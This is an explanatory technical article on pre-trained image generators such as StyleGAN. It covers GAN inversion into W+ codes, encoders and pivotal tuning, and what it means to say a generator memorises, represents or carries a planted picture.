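# Pre-trained image generators that can reproduce arbitrary pictures, and how far they can be trusted

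## What is a pre-trained image generator, and what does it mean to say that it contains a picture?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A different list gives a different picture. "Pre-trained" means that someone else has already trained the network and shared its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in a file, so the recipient only has to run it. A well-known example is StyleGAN, a generator of human faces that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA described and released in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018).

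The input numbers usually come from a random number generator, and the outputs look like faces, but the numbers can also be chosen deliberately. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched for inputs that made the face generator output recognisable cats, cars and paintings. Whether this means the network "contains" those pictures, or can memorise anything, depends on what "contains" means. The word covers at least four different things, and distinguishing them requires some technical concepts. A company that runs other people's generators needs to know which meaning applies before it can decide whether to worry about what else is in them.

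### Training a GAN

The list of numbers that determines the picture is called the latent code, or code. In ordinary use, codes are drawn at random from a probability distribution called the sampling distribution. This is usually a standard normal, which means that each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training aims to make the pictures generated from these codes follow the same distribution as real pictures of the chosen kind.

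StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Two networks train together. The generator G turns a code z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is a real training picture. Both work on one quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

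$$\underset{\text{real pictures } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random codes } z}{\text{average}} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

The first term is large when D gives real pictures high scores, and the second is large when D gives generated pictures low scores. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In practice, training alternates between adjusting D's weights using a small batch of real and generated pictures and adjusting G's weights using a fresh batch of codes.

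For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the distribution of real pictures and p_g that of generated ones. Substituting this into the formula shows that the generator does best when p_g equals p_data, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for every picture. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this point, because the standard convergence theorems require a much better-behaved loss function than two neural networks produce, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

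In the formula, G appears only in the second term, so the generator learns about the training pictures only through the discriminator. That term is an average over codes drawn from the sampling distribution. Codes that are almost never drawn contribute almost nothing to the average, so training barely constrains what the generator outputs for them.

### Why people download generators

Training an image generator takes a lot of computing, and developing one can take far more than the final training run. StyleGAN took about a week to train on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, using 70,000 photographs that the researchers had collected from Flickr, aligned, cropped and filtered. Its successor StyleGAN2, described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), took nine days to train on faces. The final face model used 0.68 megawatt-hours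 of electricity. The whole project, including exploration, used 132 megawatt-hours and the equivalent of about 51 years of computing time on a single processor.

Someone who downloads the weights skips all of that. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, note that a downloader may also lack the training data and the expertise to make a notoriously unstable procedure work. They expect many companies to take their models from public "model zoos", sometimes from unvetted suppliers. The recipient then has white-box access, meaning they can inspect every weight, but lacks the means to train a replacement for comparison.

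### StyleGAN and its code spaces

StyleGAN has two parts. The eight-layer mapping network transforms the sampled code z, which is 512 numbers, into another 512 numbers, w. The spaces of possible z and w are called Z and W. The synthesis network then builds the picture from w. It starts from a 4 × 4 grid of learned values, the same for every picture, and works up through nine resolutions to 1024 × 1024. Each resolution has two layers, for a total of eighteen.

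The code w acts on each layer of the synthesis network separately. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values. The network rescales each map to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies it by one number and adds another. A learned linear formula computes both numbers from w. Karras and colleagues swapped the code at some layers and not others, and found that the coarsest layers govern pose and face shape, the middle ones hairstyle and smaller facial features, and the finest mainly colour and microstructure.

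Ordinarily all eighteen layers get the same w, but each can take a different one. Abdal and colleagues gave every layer its own 512 numbers, 9,216 in total, and the space of these longer codes is called W+. A generator's range for a given space is the set of all pictures it can output from codes in that space. The range for W+ includes the range for W, since eighteen identical codes are a special case, and the range for W includes the range for Z. Each range can be much larger than the one it includes. Many points in W correspond to no z, and training gives no reason to expect good pictures there. StyleGAN's training mixed at most two codes per picture, so eighteen unrelated codes are far outside anything the network was trained on. When Karras and colleagues mixed four, their measure of image quality got about twice as bad.

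Every layer also receives a grid of random noise, with one value per pixel at that layer's resolution. Together these grids hold about 2.8 million numbers, hundreds of times more than a W+ code. In normal use they affect only fine details, such as where individual hairs fall. But someone searching for inputs that reproduce a picture can adjust the noise too. When Karras and colleagues did this for StyleGAN2, they had to add a penalty to stop the noise from encoding the picture itself. Any statement about what a generator can output therefore has to specify which inputs can be adjusted.

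### Diffusion models

Most research on this subject concerns GANs, but researchers have asked the same questions about diffusion models, which work differently. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) adds a random amount of noise to real pictures and trains a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the procedure starts from pure noise of the same dimensions, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. Because of the fresh noise, one starting point can lead to many pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise. Each starting noise then gives exactly one picture and serves as its latent code, though this code is very long, with as many numbers as the picture has pixel values.

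### Measuring closeness and quality

How closely a generator can reproduce a given picture is measured by the reconstruction error, which is the distance between that picture and the closest output anyone has found. A large error may only mean that the search was poor. Karras and colleagues could not reliably recover codes even for pictures that the original StyleGAN had generated, for which a code certainly exists.

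The simplest distance measure compares pixels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel difference on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for closer matches. It can mislead, because blurring a photograph barely changes the pixel values but makes it look quite different. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points this out and proposes an alternative, LPIPS, which runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower LPIPS score means the pictures are more alike.

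FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, scores a whole set of pictures rather than a single one. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. It passes real pictures and some 50,000 generated ones through a recognition network, summarises each set of activations by its mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. Karras and colleagues show generators with identical FID but visibly different quality, which they attribute to the recognition network's bias towards texture over shape. A more basic limit for judging trust is that FID covers only codes drawn in the ordinary way, so a picture whose code is never drawn does not affect the score.

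### Overparameterised weights and overparameterised codes

People often explain the cats and cars by saying the generator is "overparameterised", meaning that it has more adjustable numbers than its task needs. "Adjustable numbers" could refer to either of two quite different sets.

One place a generator could store pictures is in its weights. StyleGAN has 26.2 million weights, or about 374 for each of its 70,000 training photographs, and each photograph consists of more than three million pixel values. The network could perhaps store a few photographs in detail, but not all of them.

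The other is the code. A W+ code has eighteen times as many numbers as the code used in ordinary sampling, and a user searching for a picture adjusts those numbers while leaving the weights unchanged. The extra numbers matter for what the user can make the finished network produce, whereas extra weights matter for what training can store.

### Four claims about one picture

Courts have already had to decide whether a model contains a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe two rulings from 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, but an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in that case. The possible meanings of "contains" are easier to distinguish in a made-up case than in a real one. Suppose that a small generator,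 trained on pictures of handwritten digits, takes a code of 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that we want to know whether it contains a picture of a stop sign.

The stop sign may be representable, meaning that some code in the space under discussion produces an output close enough to it under the agreed measure and tolerance. Suppose a search finds such a code, and one of its numbers is 10. A standard normal draw lands that far from zero less than once in 10²² tries, so no ordinary user would ever see the sign. Such a code can exist even if the training data contained no stop signs.

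The claim that stop signs appear in ordinary sampling is much stronger. It can be tested by drawing codes as intended and counting the outputs within the tolerance, since any one exact picture has essentially no chance of coming up. If a million draws produce three stop signs, the generator's users have a small but real problem, whatever the cause. If they produce none, the rate is probably below about three in a million, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

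To say that a generator has memorised a picture of a stop sign is to make a claim about how it was trained. For example, a photograph of one particular sign, with a dent and a sticker, might appear two hundred times in the training data, and the finished generator might reproduce the dent and the sticker. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation as the possibility of reconstructing from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. A picture that was never in the training data cannot meet that definition, however well some code reproduces it. If the picture was there, the cleanest test would be to retrain the generator without it and see whether the dent disappears, but someone who has only downloaded the generator cannot afford to do that. Goodfellow and colleagues compared generated pictures with their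 nearest neighbours in the training set, which takes less computation. That comparison can expose copying in the samples shown, but it cannot rule out copying elsewhere.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also discuss an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because its length, measured precisely enough and converted to text, contains any newspaper article. They reject the comparison for language models that have memorised articles, because training put the text into the weights. The comparison is stronger for a picture that a generator can merely represent, since the information may come largely from whoever chose the code.

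Finally, someone may have planted the stop sign by altering the weights or the architecture so that a code of their choosing produces it. Rawat and colleagues did this to make a generator of handwritten digits produce a colourful icon of a devil's face. They also prove that if the planted pictures are entirely unlike the normal ones, and normal sampling is to stay perfectly clean, the codes that trigger them must have probability zero in ordinary use. A perfectly planted stop sign would therefore never show up in the million draws. It differs from a merely representable one because a person put it there on purpose, but the output alone may look the same in both cases.

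A picture that turns up in sampling is representable, and so is a planted one, provided the code space under discussion includes its trigger. But a code for the stop sign does not by itself show that users will encounter the picture, that it was in the training data, or that the supplier planted it.

The phrase "it can memorise any image" can mean several things. It may mean that a suitable code exists for every picture, which is a claim about the generator's range and involves no memorising, since the weights do not change. It may mean that training would store any picture added to the data, which depends on the number of weights, the number of pictures and how often each one repeats. It may also mean that a supplier could tie any chosen picture to a secret code. A worried reader may take it to mean that any picture might appear in normal use. Evidence for one of these readings often does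 not support the others, and they call for different precautions: control over who picks the codes, knowledge of the training data, or a reason to trust the supplier.

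## How was a generator of faces made to draw cats, cars and paintings?

Abdal and colleagues used NVIDIA's StyleGAN, trained on face photographs from its FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) collection, and searched for a separate code for each picture they wanted to reproduce. The general method, gradient-based inversion, already existed. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, had used it to find out which attributes of a dataset a GAN could reproduce, and Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Generator Reversal*, had described it in a few lines of pseudocode.

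Kilcher and colleagues worked with pictures no larger than 64 × 64 pixels, though, and their method was hard to apply to larger networks. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, tried it on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, NVIDIA's design before StyleGAN, and found that searches over the code quickly got stuck. So it was not obvious that anyone could make StyleGAN reproduce even a given face at 1024 × 1024 pixels, let alone a car.

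### The search

The search needs a code to start from. For faces, the best start was the average code, which Karras and colleagues define as the mean of w over random draws of z. It produces a sort of average face. For other pictures, random numbers worked better. The generator turns the starting code into a picture, which at first looks nothing like the target, and a formula called the loss measures the difference between the two as a single number.

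The search then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if a number in the W+ code changed slightly, for each of the code's 9,216 numbers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all of these rates in one backward pass through the network. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the search changes only the code, moving each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The generator then runs again with the new code, and the cycle repeats. Abdal and colleagues ran 5,000 cycles per picture, which took less than seven minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Anyone with the weights can run this search, since computing the gradient requires nothing else.

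The search can end in a local minimum, a code that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. Kilcher and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the pixel loss is bowl-shaped near a code that reproduces the target exactly, so a search that gets close enough will reach that code. The proof doesn't cover searches that start far away, so the choice of starting code matters.

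Abdal and colleagues got significantly worse results when they drew new values for StyleGAN's noise inputs at every step. They therefore drew the noise once and held it constant, and found that a different constant draw led to a similar picture.

The same loop is still in use. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) applies it to photographs of patients with asymmetric faces, but with only 30 steps, because a separate network supplies a good first guess at the code.

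### Why pixel error was not enough

The obvious loss, the average squared difference between pixels, is a poor guide because it favours a smooth picture over a detailed one that is slightly out of place. Suppose the target is a cat with thin white whiskers. An output whose whiskers sit a few pixels too far to the left is wrong both where the whiskers should be and where it puts them, while an output with no whiskers is wrong only where they should be. A search that minimises this loss therefore tends to end at a blur.

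Abdal and colleagues added a perceptual term that works much like LPIPS, comparing the two pictures' activations at four layers of the image-recognition network VGG-16. The first layers of such a network respond mostly to edges and colours, and deeper ones to textures and parts of objects. With I for the target picture and G(w) for the output, the search looks for

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \; \sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\lambda_j}{N_j}\,\lVert F_j(G(w)) - F_j(I)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\lVert G(w) - I\rVert_2^2$$

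F_j denotes the activations at the j-th chosen layer, N_j the number of those activations, and N the number of pixel values. The λs set the weight of each term. The perceptual term guides the search to a promising region of the code space, and the pixel term keeps the colours and positions accurate.

To justify this choice, they ran the search on one picture from each of five classes with different losses: pixel error only, one VGG-16 layer only, that layer plus pixel error, four layers, and four layers plus pixel error. They judged by eye that four layers worked better than one and that four layers plus pixel error worked best.

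The reproductions come out slightly smooth because the perceptual term compares shrunken pictures. VGG-16 was trained on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, and its filters are tuned to that scale. Comparing pictures at StyleGAN's full 1024 × 1024 gave worse results than shrinking both to 256 × 256 first. But shrinking discards small details, so the perceptual term cannot help to restore them.

### Twenty-five pictures

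Abdal and colleagues collected 25 test pictures, five each of human faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The faces came out best. The others were somewhat worse but clearly recognisable, including the cars and paintings, which have little in common with anything in FFHQ.

Abdal and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance in W+ between each code and the average face's code. In another test, they covered parts of a face and searched for codes that would reproduce the damaged picture.

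| Target picture | Distance from the average face's code |
|---|---|
| Faces | about 31 |
| Cats | about 71 |
| Cars | about 83 |
| Paintings | about 104 |
| One intact face, for comparison with the damaged versions | 29 |
| The face with its eyes covered | 35 |
| The face with its nose covered | 39 |
| The face with eyes, nose and mouth covered | 38 |

As one would expect, damaged faces lie between intact faces and cats, and cats, which have two eyes above a nose, lie closer to the average face than cars do. Faces are also close to each other, while paintings are far from both the faces and each other. Abdal and colleagues conclude that faces form a cluster in W+ and that other pictures are scattered around it.

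The final loss is harder to interpret because it does not simply grow with the damage. It was 0.204 (in units of 100,000) for the intact face and ranged from 0.233 to 0.311 for the damaged ones. Among those, covering the nose alone gave the highest loss, and covering the eyes and mouth together gave the lowest. The search reproduced the covered patches instead of filling in the missing features, since nothing in W+ forces the result to be a complete face.

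The distances also depend on how long the search runs. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) ran a W+ search on StyleGAN2 and measured at each step how unusual the code was compared with a million codes from the mapping network. Without a constraint on the search, the code kept getting more unusual while the picture barely improved. Some of the distance between a car's code and the average face's code may therefore be unnecessary for drawing the car.

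### One code or eighteen

Abdal and colleagues first searched W and did not get reasonable results, but searching W+ worked. In W all eighteen layers share one code, so choosing a code for its coarse layout also fixes the textures and colours, and a face generator has learned combinations of these that suit faces. In W+ each layer has its own code, so the search can combine a layout with an unrelated texture, even if the two never occurred together in training.

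Two other groups have measured how much this freedom helps, though with the kind of pictures each generator was trained on. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation*, searched for codes for 100 celebrity portraits. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, used 20 photographs for each of four StyleGAN2 generators. The errors below are LPIPS distances, so lower is better.

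| Pictures and generator | Z | W | W+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, StyleGAN (Gabbay and Hoshen) | 0.842 | 0.398 | 0.345 |
| Faces, StyleGAN2 (Wulff and Torralba) | – | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Cars, StyleGAN2 (Wulff and Torralba) | – | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Horses, StyleGAN2 (Wulff and Torralba) | – | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Churches, StyleGAN2 (Wulff and Torralba) | – | 0.32 | 0.13 |

W+ has the best result in every row. Its margin is less certain, because Wulff and Torralba ran the W+ searches for 10,000 steps and the W searches for only 1,000. In Gabbay and Hoshen's test, by far the largest gain came from moving from Z to W, which skips the mapping network. So W works at least partly for faces, and the separate codes of W+ seem indispensable only for cats and cars.

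Older designs do worse than StyleGAN. Gabbay and Hoshen got an error of 0.599 with Progressive GAN and 0.654 with another earlier face generator, although both had been trained on the collection that the test portraits came from and StyleGAN had not. In those designs the code enters only at the first layer, so a search cannot adjust the later layers separately. This can limit how well they reproduce pictures from outside the training data. Bau and colleagues' bedroom generator, a Progressive GAN, redrew photographs of other scenes as bedrooms, though their method may be partly responsible, because it penalised the search for straying from what the generator's early layers normally produce.

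Karras and colleagues, who made StyleGAN, acknowledge that W+ gives closer matches, but object that it can also match "arbitrary images that should have no latent representation". For StyleGAN2 they searched W instead, because they wanted to be able to tell whether a given picture had come from their generator, and W+ is useless for that because nearly any picture can be matched in it. Those who mainly want a close match still tend to choose W+, as *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) does.

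To test whether 9,216 adjustable numbers are enough to draw a cat with any network of this shape, Abdal and colleagues repeated the search on a StyleGAN with random weights instead of trained ones. The results were much worse in both W+ and W. So training on faces must have given the network something that is also useful for drawing cats and cars.

Kilcher and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite. Their generators with random weights did reproduce small pictures, and the general outline was recognisable after only five steps. But their codes had 200 numbers and their smallest pictures only 784 pixel values, whereas a StyleGAN picture has over three million, so each number in their codes had to account for far fewer pixel values. It is also unclear from the control whether the random network is unable to output the cat, or whether a good code exists and the search failed to find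 it.

### Blends, swaps and the face underneath

Reproducing a picture of a cat does not show that the generator represents it as a cat, so Abdal and colleagues tried to edit the pictures by changing their codes. In ordinary use, moving gradually from one face's code to another's produces a series of plausible faces, and directions in the code space often correspond to properties such as age or expression. If the cat's code were meaningful in the same way, similar operations should work on it.

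The first test was blending, which takes a weighted average of two codes, λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂, and generates pictures for values of λ between 0 and 1. Two faces blended well, but two non-face pictures did not, even when they came from the same class. The pictures in between showed the ghostly outlines of human faces.

Abdal and colleagues conjecture from this that when the generator produces a cat or a car, its early layers, which govern layout and shape, still build something like a face, and its later layers paint over it until it is no longer recognisable. This would explain why a face appears halfway between two codes, where the later layers' settings suit neither image and no longer hide it.

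The ghostly faces alone are weak evidence for this, because blending moves towards the average face and might produce traces of a face even if neither end contained a hidden one. For example, if two codes lie 71 units from the average face in unrelated directions, the point halfway between them lies only about 50 units from it. Wulff and Torralba also blended a car with a face, but they describe the pictures in between as mostly noise.

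A second test bears on the conjecture more directly. Abdal and colleagues gave the early layers the codes found for one picture and the later layers the codes found for another. When the first picture was a face, it kept its shape and took on the colours and textures of the second, as in style transfer. When the first picture was a cat or a painting, the colours and textures still changed, but much of the original structure was lost. If the early layers had held the cat's structure, it should have survived, so its loss suggests that the later layers were drawing much of the cat, as the conjecture predicts. This isn't proof, because codes this far from normal may interact oddly when combined. Examining the network's feature maps layer by layer would be a better test.

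The third test was expression transfer. For example, subtracting the code of a person's neutral face from the code of the same person smiling gives a difference that can be added to another face's code to make that face smile. This worked on faces, which shows that the codes found for real photographs fit at least partly into the structure that training had created.

The contrast between faces and everything else is less sharp than these tests suggest, because a W+ search can also find poor codes for faces. Wulff and Torralba ran their searches with and without a penalty for codes unlike those the mapping network produces. They then generated the midpoint between pairs of pictures and asked 22 people which version looked more realistic. For faces, people chose the penalised version about 90% of the time, even though the unpenalised codes had matched the original photographs more closely.

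### Where the method struggled

A face generator that can reproduce cats and cars can still have trouble with a face in the wrong position. The FFHQ photographs are aligned so that the face is upright and centred. When Abdal and colleagues shifted a face sideways, the search sometimes failed to produce a valid face. When they rotated or resized it, the resulting face was blurred and lacked many details. The problem persisted after the first StyleGAN. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021) reports that W+ searches still fail to find codes in the normal region for such pictures, and it proposes another code space to handle them. Shifted faces are an exception to Wulff and Torralba's claim that W+ can draw virtually any image.

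The missing detail was considerable. In a follow-up, Image2StyleGAN++, Abdal and colleagues measured reproductions from W+ codes alone at 19 to 22 decibels of PSNR. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range, so these are good likenesses but far from exact copies. When they then held the code fixed and searched the noise inputs as well, the figure rose to between 39 and 45 decibels. At 45 decibels, the typical error is about half a percent of the brightness range.

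The order of the two searches mattered. Adjusting the code and noise together, using only pixel error, gave an almost perfect match, but the noise then contained much of the picture, so replacing it with new random noise ruined the result. Reported near-exact reproductions therefore usually depend on the noise inputs.

Abdal and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with StyleGANs trained on cars, cats and bedrooms from LSUN, a large and loosely curated photo collection. These generators reproduced the test pictures poorly. The car and cat generators did badly even with pictures of their own subject, and blending failed in those two as well. Abdal and colleagues blame the training data, since LSUN pictures vary far more in pose, scale and quality than the FFHQ faces.

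Later results make that explanation doubtful. Gabbay and Hoshen reproduced cats with the LSUN cat generator and found the quality very high. Wulff and Torralba's StyleGAN2 car generator, also trained on LSUN, had a lower W+ error on real cars than the face generator had on real faces. StyleGAN2 used the same data as StyleGAN but a different network. Karras and colleagues had added a term to its training that makes the picture change more evenly as the code changes, and they found that this made the generator significantly easier to invert. The first version's difficulties with cars and cats may have come more from the search than from limits on what the generator could output. But neither later test tried these generators on other kinds of pictures, so a face generator could still be unusually versatile.

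The evaluation used only five pictures per class, chosen by the people who designed the method and judged mostly by eye, so it cannot give a success rate for cars or paintings in general. The reported losses are a poor independent check because the search was minimising them. Gabbay and Hoshen avoided this problem by searching with one measure and scoring with another. Zhu and colleagues later used 120 photographs, several measures and human raters, but they were mainly interested in whether people could edit the results.

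One recognisable car is enough to show that a generator trained only on faces can output other things, so the sample size hardly matters for this central claim. The search also takes little enough compute that anyone with the weights can repeat it. But 25 examples cannot establish the much larger claim that the generator can produce any picture.

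## What do later methods of finding codes add?

Most researchers who worked on inversion after 2019 wanted to edit photographs, for example to make someone smile or look older by changing a code. The original W+ search was too slow for this, and changing its codes often gave poor edits. Some newer methods adjust only the code, others adjust the noise or the values inside the network, and some change the weights. What a good match shows about the generator's contents therefore depends on the method used.

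### Encoders and hybrids

An encoder is a second network that takes a picture and outputs a code for it in one pass, without a search. The generator's weights stay frozen while the encoder trains. *Encoding in Style* (2020) introduced an encoder called pSp, which predicts all eighteen vectors of a W+ code as offsets from the average code. pSp takes about 0.03 seconds per picture, while a gradient search takes minutes.

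Encoders are fast, but one trained on faces has learned only how to encode faces. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* reports that moving a face 150 pixels in a random direction lowered pSp's PSNR from 20.5 to 16.5 decibels, while that of a W+ search fell only from 25.6 to 23.9. So if an encoder fails on a picture of a car, the generator may still have a good code for it.

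Hybrid methods use the encoder's guess as the starting point for a gradient search. A good starting point makes the search less likely to get stuck. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) describes this approach for out-of-domain pictures, but for image-generating networks in general rather than for StyleGAN.

The best method depends on the application. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) uses an encoder for the faces it has to process in real time. It uses a slow search for the reference pictures that supply a style, because their codes can be stored and reused.

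### Faithful codes and editable codes

An edit is usually a fixed change to a code, such as adding a vector that makes faces look older. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which codes that match a photograph more closely tend to respond worse to such edits.

They illustrate this with a car. They drew a code from W, generated the car, and then searched W+ for a code that reproduced the picture. When they applied the same edits to both codes, the original gave normal cars and the W+ code gave warped ones. Since the two codes gave nearly the same picture before editing, the problem must lie in the code.

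A W+ code can differ from what the generator received in training in two ways. Its eighteen vectors can differ from each other, and each can be a vector that the mapping network would never produce. Tov and colleagues built an encoder, e4e, that limits both. It predicts one vector for all the layers plus a set of offsets, which can grow only gradually during training. A discriminator, trained as in a GAN, penalises vectors that do not resemble the mapping network's output.

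Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, made the first kind of departure adjustable. They added a penalty to the W+ search, which then minimises

$$D(G(w), x) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{18} \lVert w_j - \bar{w} \rVert_2^2$$

Here D is a perceptual distance, x is the photograph, w_j is the vector for layer j, and w̄ is the average of the eighteen vectors. A very large λ forces all the vectors to be equal, as in W, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary W+ search. In an example using one face, the code with equal vectors gave a poor likeness that aged convincingly. With λ = 0, the likeness was good but the ageing was unconvincing. With λ = 0.1, both were good.

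The likeness also held up with human judges. Singh and colleagues showed annotators pairs of pictures of the same celebrity and asked whether they showed the same person or a look-alike. They answered "the same person" for 66.7% of pairs that included a reconstruction and 68.3% of pairs of real photographs. For faces, a code can stay fairly close to W without losing much likeness. Cats and cars are harder for a face generator, because the W search that Abdal and colleagues tried did not give reasonable results for such pictures.

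### Noise inputs and feature maps

Finding a code and then adjusting StyleGAN's noise inputs gives a much closer match to the picture than the code alone. Abdal and colleagues used 5,000 steps for the code and then 3,000 for the noise. When they adjusted the code again, the picture became smooth and the PSNR fell from 39.5 to 20 decibels, because the fine detail had depended on that particular combination of code and noise.

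*Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Generation* (Sypetkowski, 2023) describes the penalty that Karras and colleagues use to stop the noise from encoding the picture. The procedure multiplies each noise value by its neighbour's, averages the products, and repeats this at several scales. The average is close to zero for independent random values, but usually not for a picture, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Penalising averages far from zero therefore keeps most of the picture out of the noise.

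Other methods adjust one of the feature maps inside the synthesis network. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* does this for faces that are shifted, rotated or resized. It replaces the output of the early layers with a 16 × 16 map of 512 channels (about 131,000 numbers), and adjusts both this map and the ordinary codes for the later layers. Moving the map sideways moves the face sideways, so the PSNR was about 26.4 decibels whether the face was centred or 150 pixels off-centre. Sypetkowski's related method can put several faces in one picture, using a generator trained on single faces.

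Finer maps give closer matches but allow fewer edits. With an 8 × 8 map, the PSNR was only about 23.5 decibels, but users could still change the pose of the head. They could not change it with a 16 × 16 map, because the layers that control pose come before that map. Even the finer map did not work for pictures too different from the training data.

Bobkov, Titov and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Details*, went much further with an encoder called StyleFeatureEditor. It predicts a 64 × 64 map with 512 channels and inserts it about halfway through the generator. The map has 2.1 million numbers, two thirds as many as the colour values in a 1024 × 1024 picture. To make edits work, they had to train another network that adjusts the map to suit each edit. A close match obtained this way shows that the later layers can turn a very detailed map into a picture. It shows little about what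 the whole generator can do with an ordinary code, because the encoder has supplied most of the detail.

### Changing the weights

Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, adjust the generator as well as the code. They first search W for a code that gives a rough likeness, called the pivot. Then they hold the pivot constant and train the generator's weights for 350 steps so that the pivot produces the photograph. They compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board. The procedure takes less than three minutes.

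On a thousand celebrity portraits, pivotal tuning had an LPIPS error of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a W+ search and 0.40 for a W search. The codes also remained editable. An edit that turned the head 15 degrees when applied to an ordinary W code turned it 14.9 degrees after pivotal tuning, but only 11.2 degrees when applied to a W+ code.

This match is no longer evidence about the released generator, because the tuning has written the picture into the weights. Running the pivot through the released generator gives only the rough likeness from the first step. *Make It So* (Bhattad, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which also changes the weights, calls an accurate match "a trivial task for a tunable generator". In effect, the tuned copy contains a planted picture, even if its maker only wanted to edit a photograph. *PTW* (2023) uses the same technique to write a watermark into a generator.

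Tuning can also change what the generator produces from other codes. When Roich and colleagues tuned one generator to reproduce twelve people, faces from unrelated codes changed identity and showed visible flaws. Adding a penalty kept those faces almost the same. At each tuning step, they picked a code 30 units from the pivot in a random direction and penalised any difference between the tuned and original generators' pictures for that code.

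*HyperStyle* (2021) avoids tuning for each picture by training a network to predict the changes to the generator's weights. It can handle some out-of-domain pictures that ordinary encoders cannot, but its matches are no better as evidence, since it also changes the weights.

The most striking out-of-domain results with altered weights come from Bhattad and colleagues, who reproduced faces, cars, animals and buildings with a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms. Their method adjusts the sampled code z and the weights together, while also training on some of the original generator's pictures and edits so that the tuning does not destroy them. Edits that relight a bedroom also worked on the other pictures. The paper shows these results only as examples, without scores.

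After pivotal tuning on the same pictures, the edited versions had wall-like patterns in the background and bed-like patterns in the foreground. Similarly, ghostly faces appeared when Abdal and colleagues blended non-face pictures. So traces of the training subject can persist even after tuning has made the unedited picture look right.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried starting from a face generator and found it "ineffective" for rooms, animals and cars. They suspect that rooms are visually richer than faces, but have not tested this. Abdal and colleagues had reproduced cats and cars with a face generator without changing its weights, but they searched W+ and did not need the edits to work.

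### A code with more numbers than the picture

All these methods give the search more to adjust after training. *Overparameterization Improves StyleGAN Inversion* (Poirier-Ginter, Lessard and colleagues, 2022) instead enlarges the code before training. Its new StyleGAN2, trained on FFHQ faces at 256 × 256 pixels, has a code of 512 × 512 numbers, or 262,144 in total. The picture has 196,608 colour values (three for each pixel).

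The change affects how the code controls each layer. The filters in a StyleGAN2 layer form a table, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. Normally the generator computes one number per column from the code and uses it in every row. Poirier-Ginter and colleagues gave each row its own vector of 512 numbers, so that every row gets different multipliers. In ordinary sampling, they draw the vector for row i as

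$$z_i = \frac{\tilde{z} + \tilde{z}^{(i)}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where z̃ is a random vector shared by all the rows and z̃⁽ⁱ⁾ is one drawn for that row alone. Dividing by √2 keeps each number standard normal. The shared part makes the rows resemble each other, which they found essential for training. They also removed the noise inputs, so none of the improvement can come from hiding detail there.

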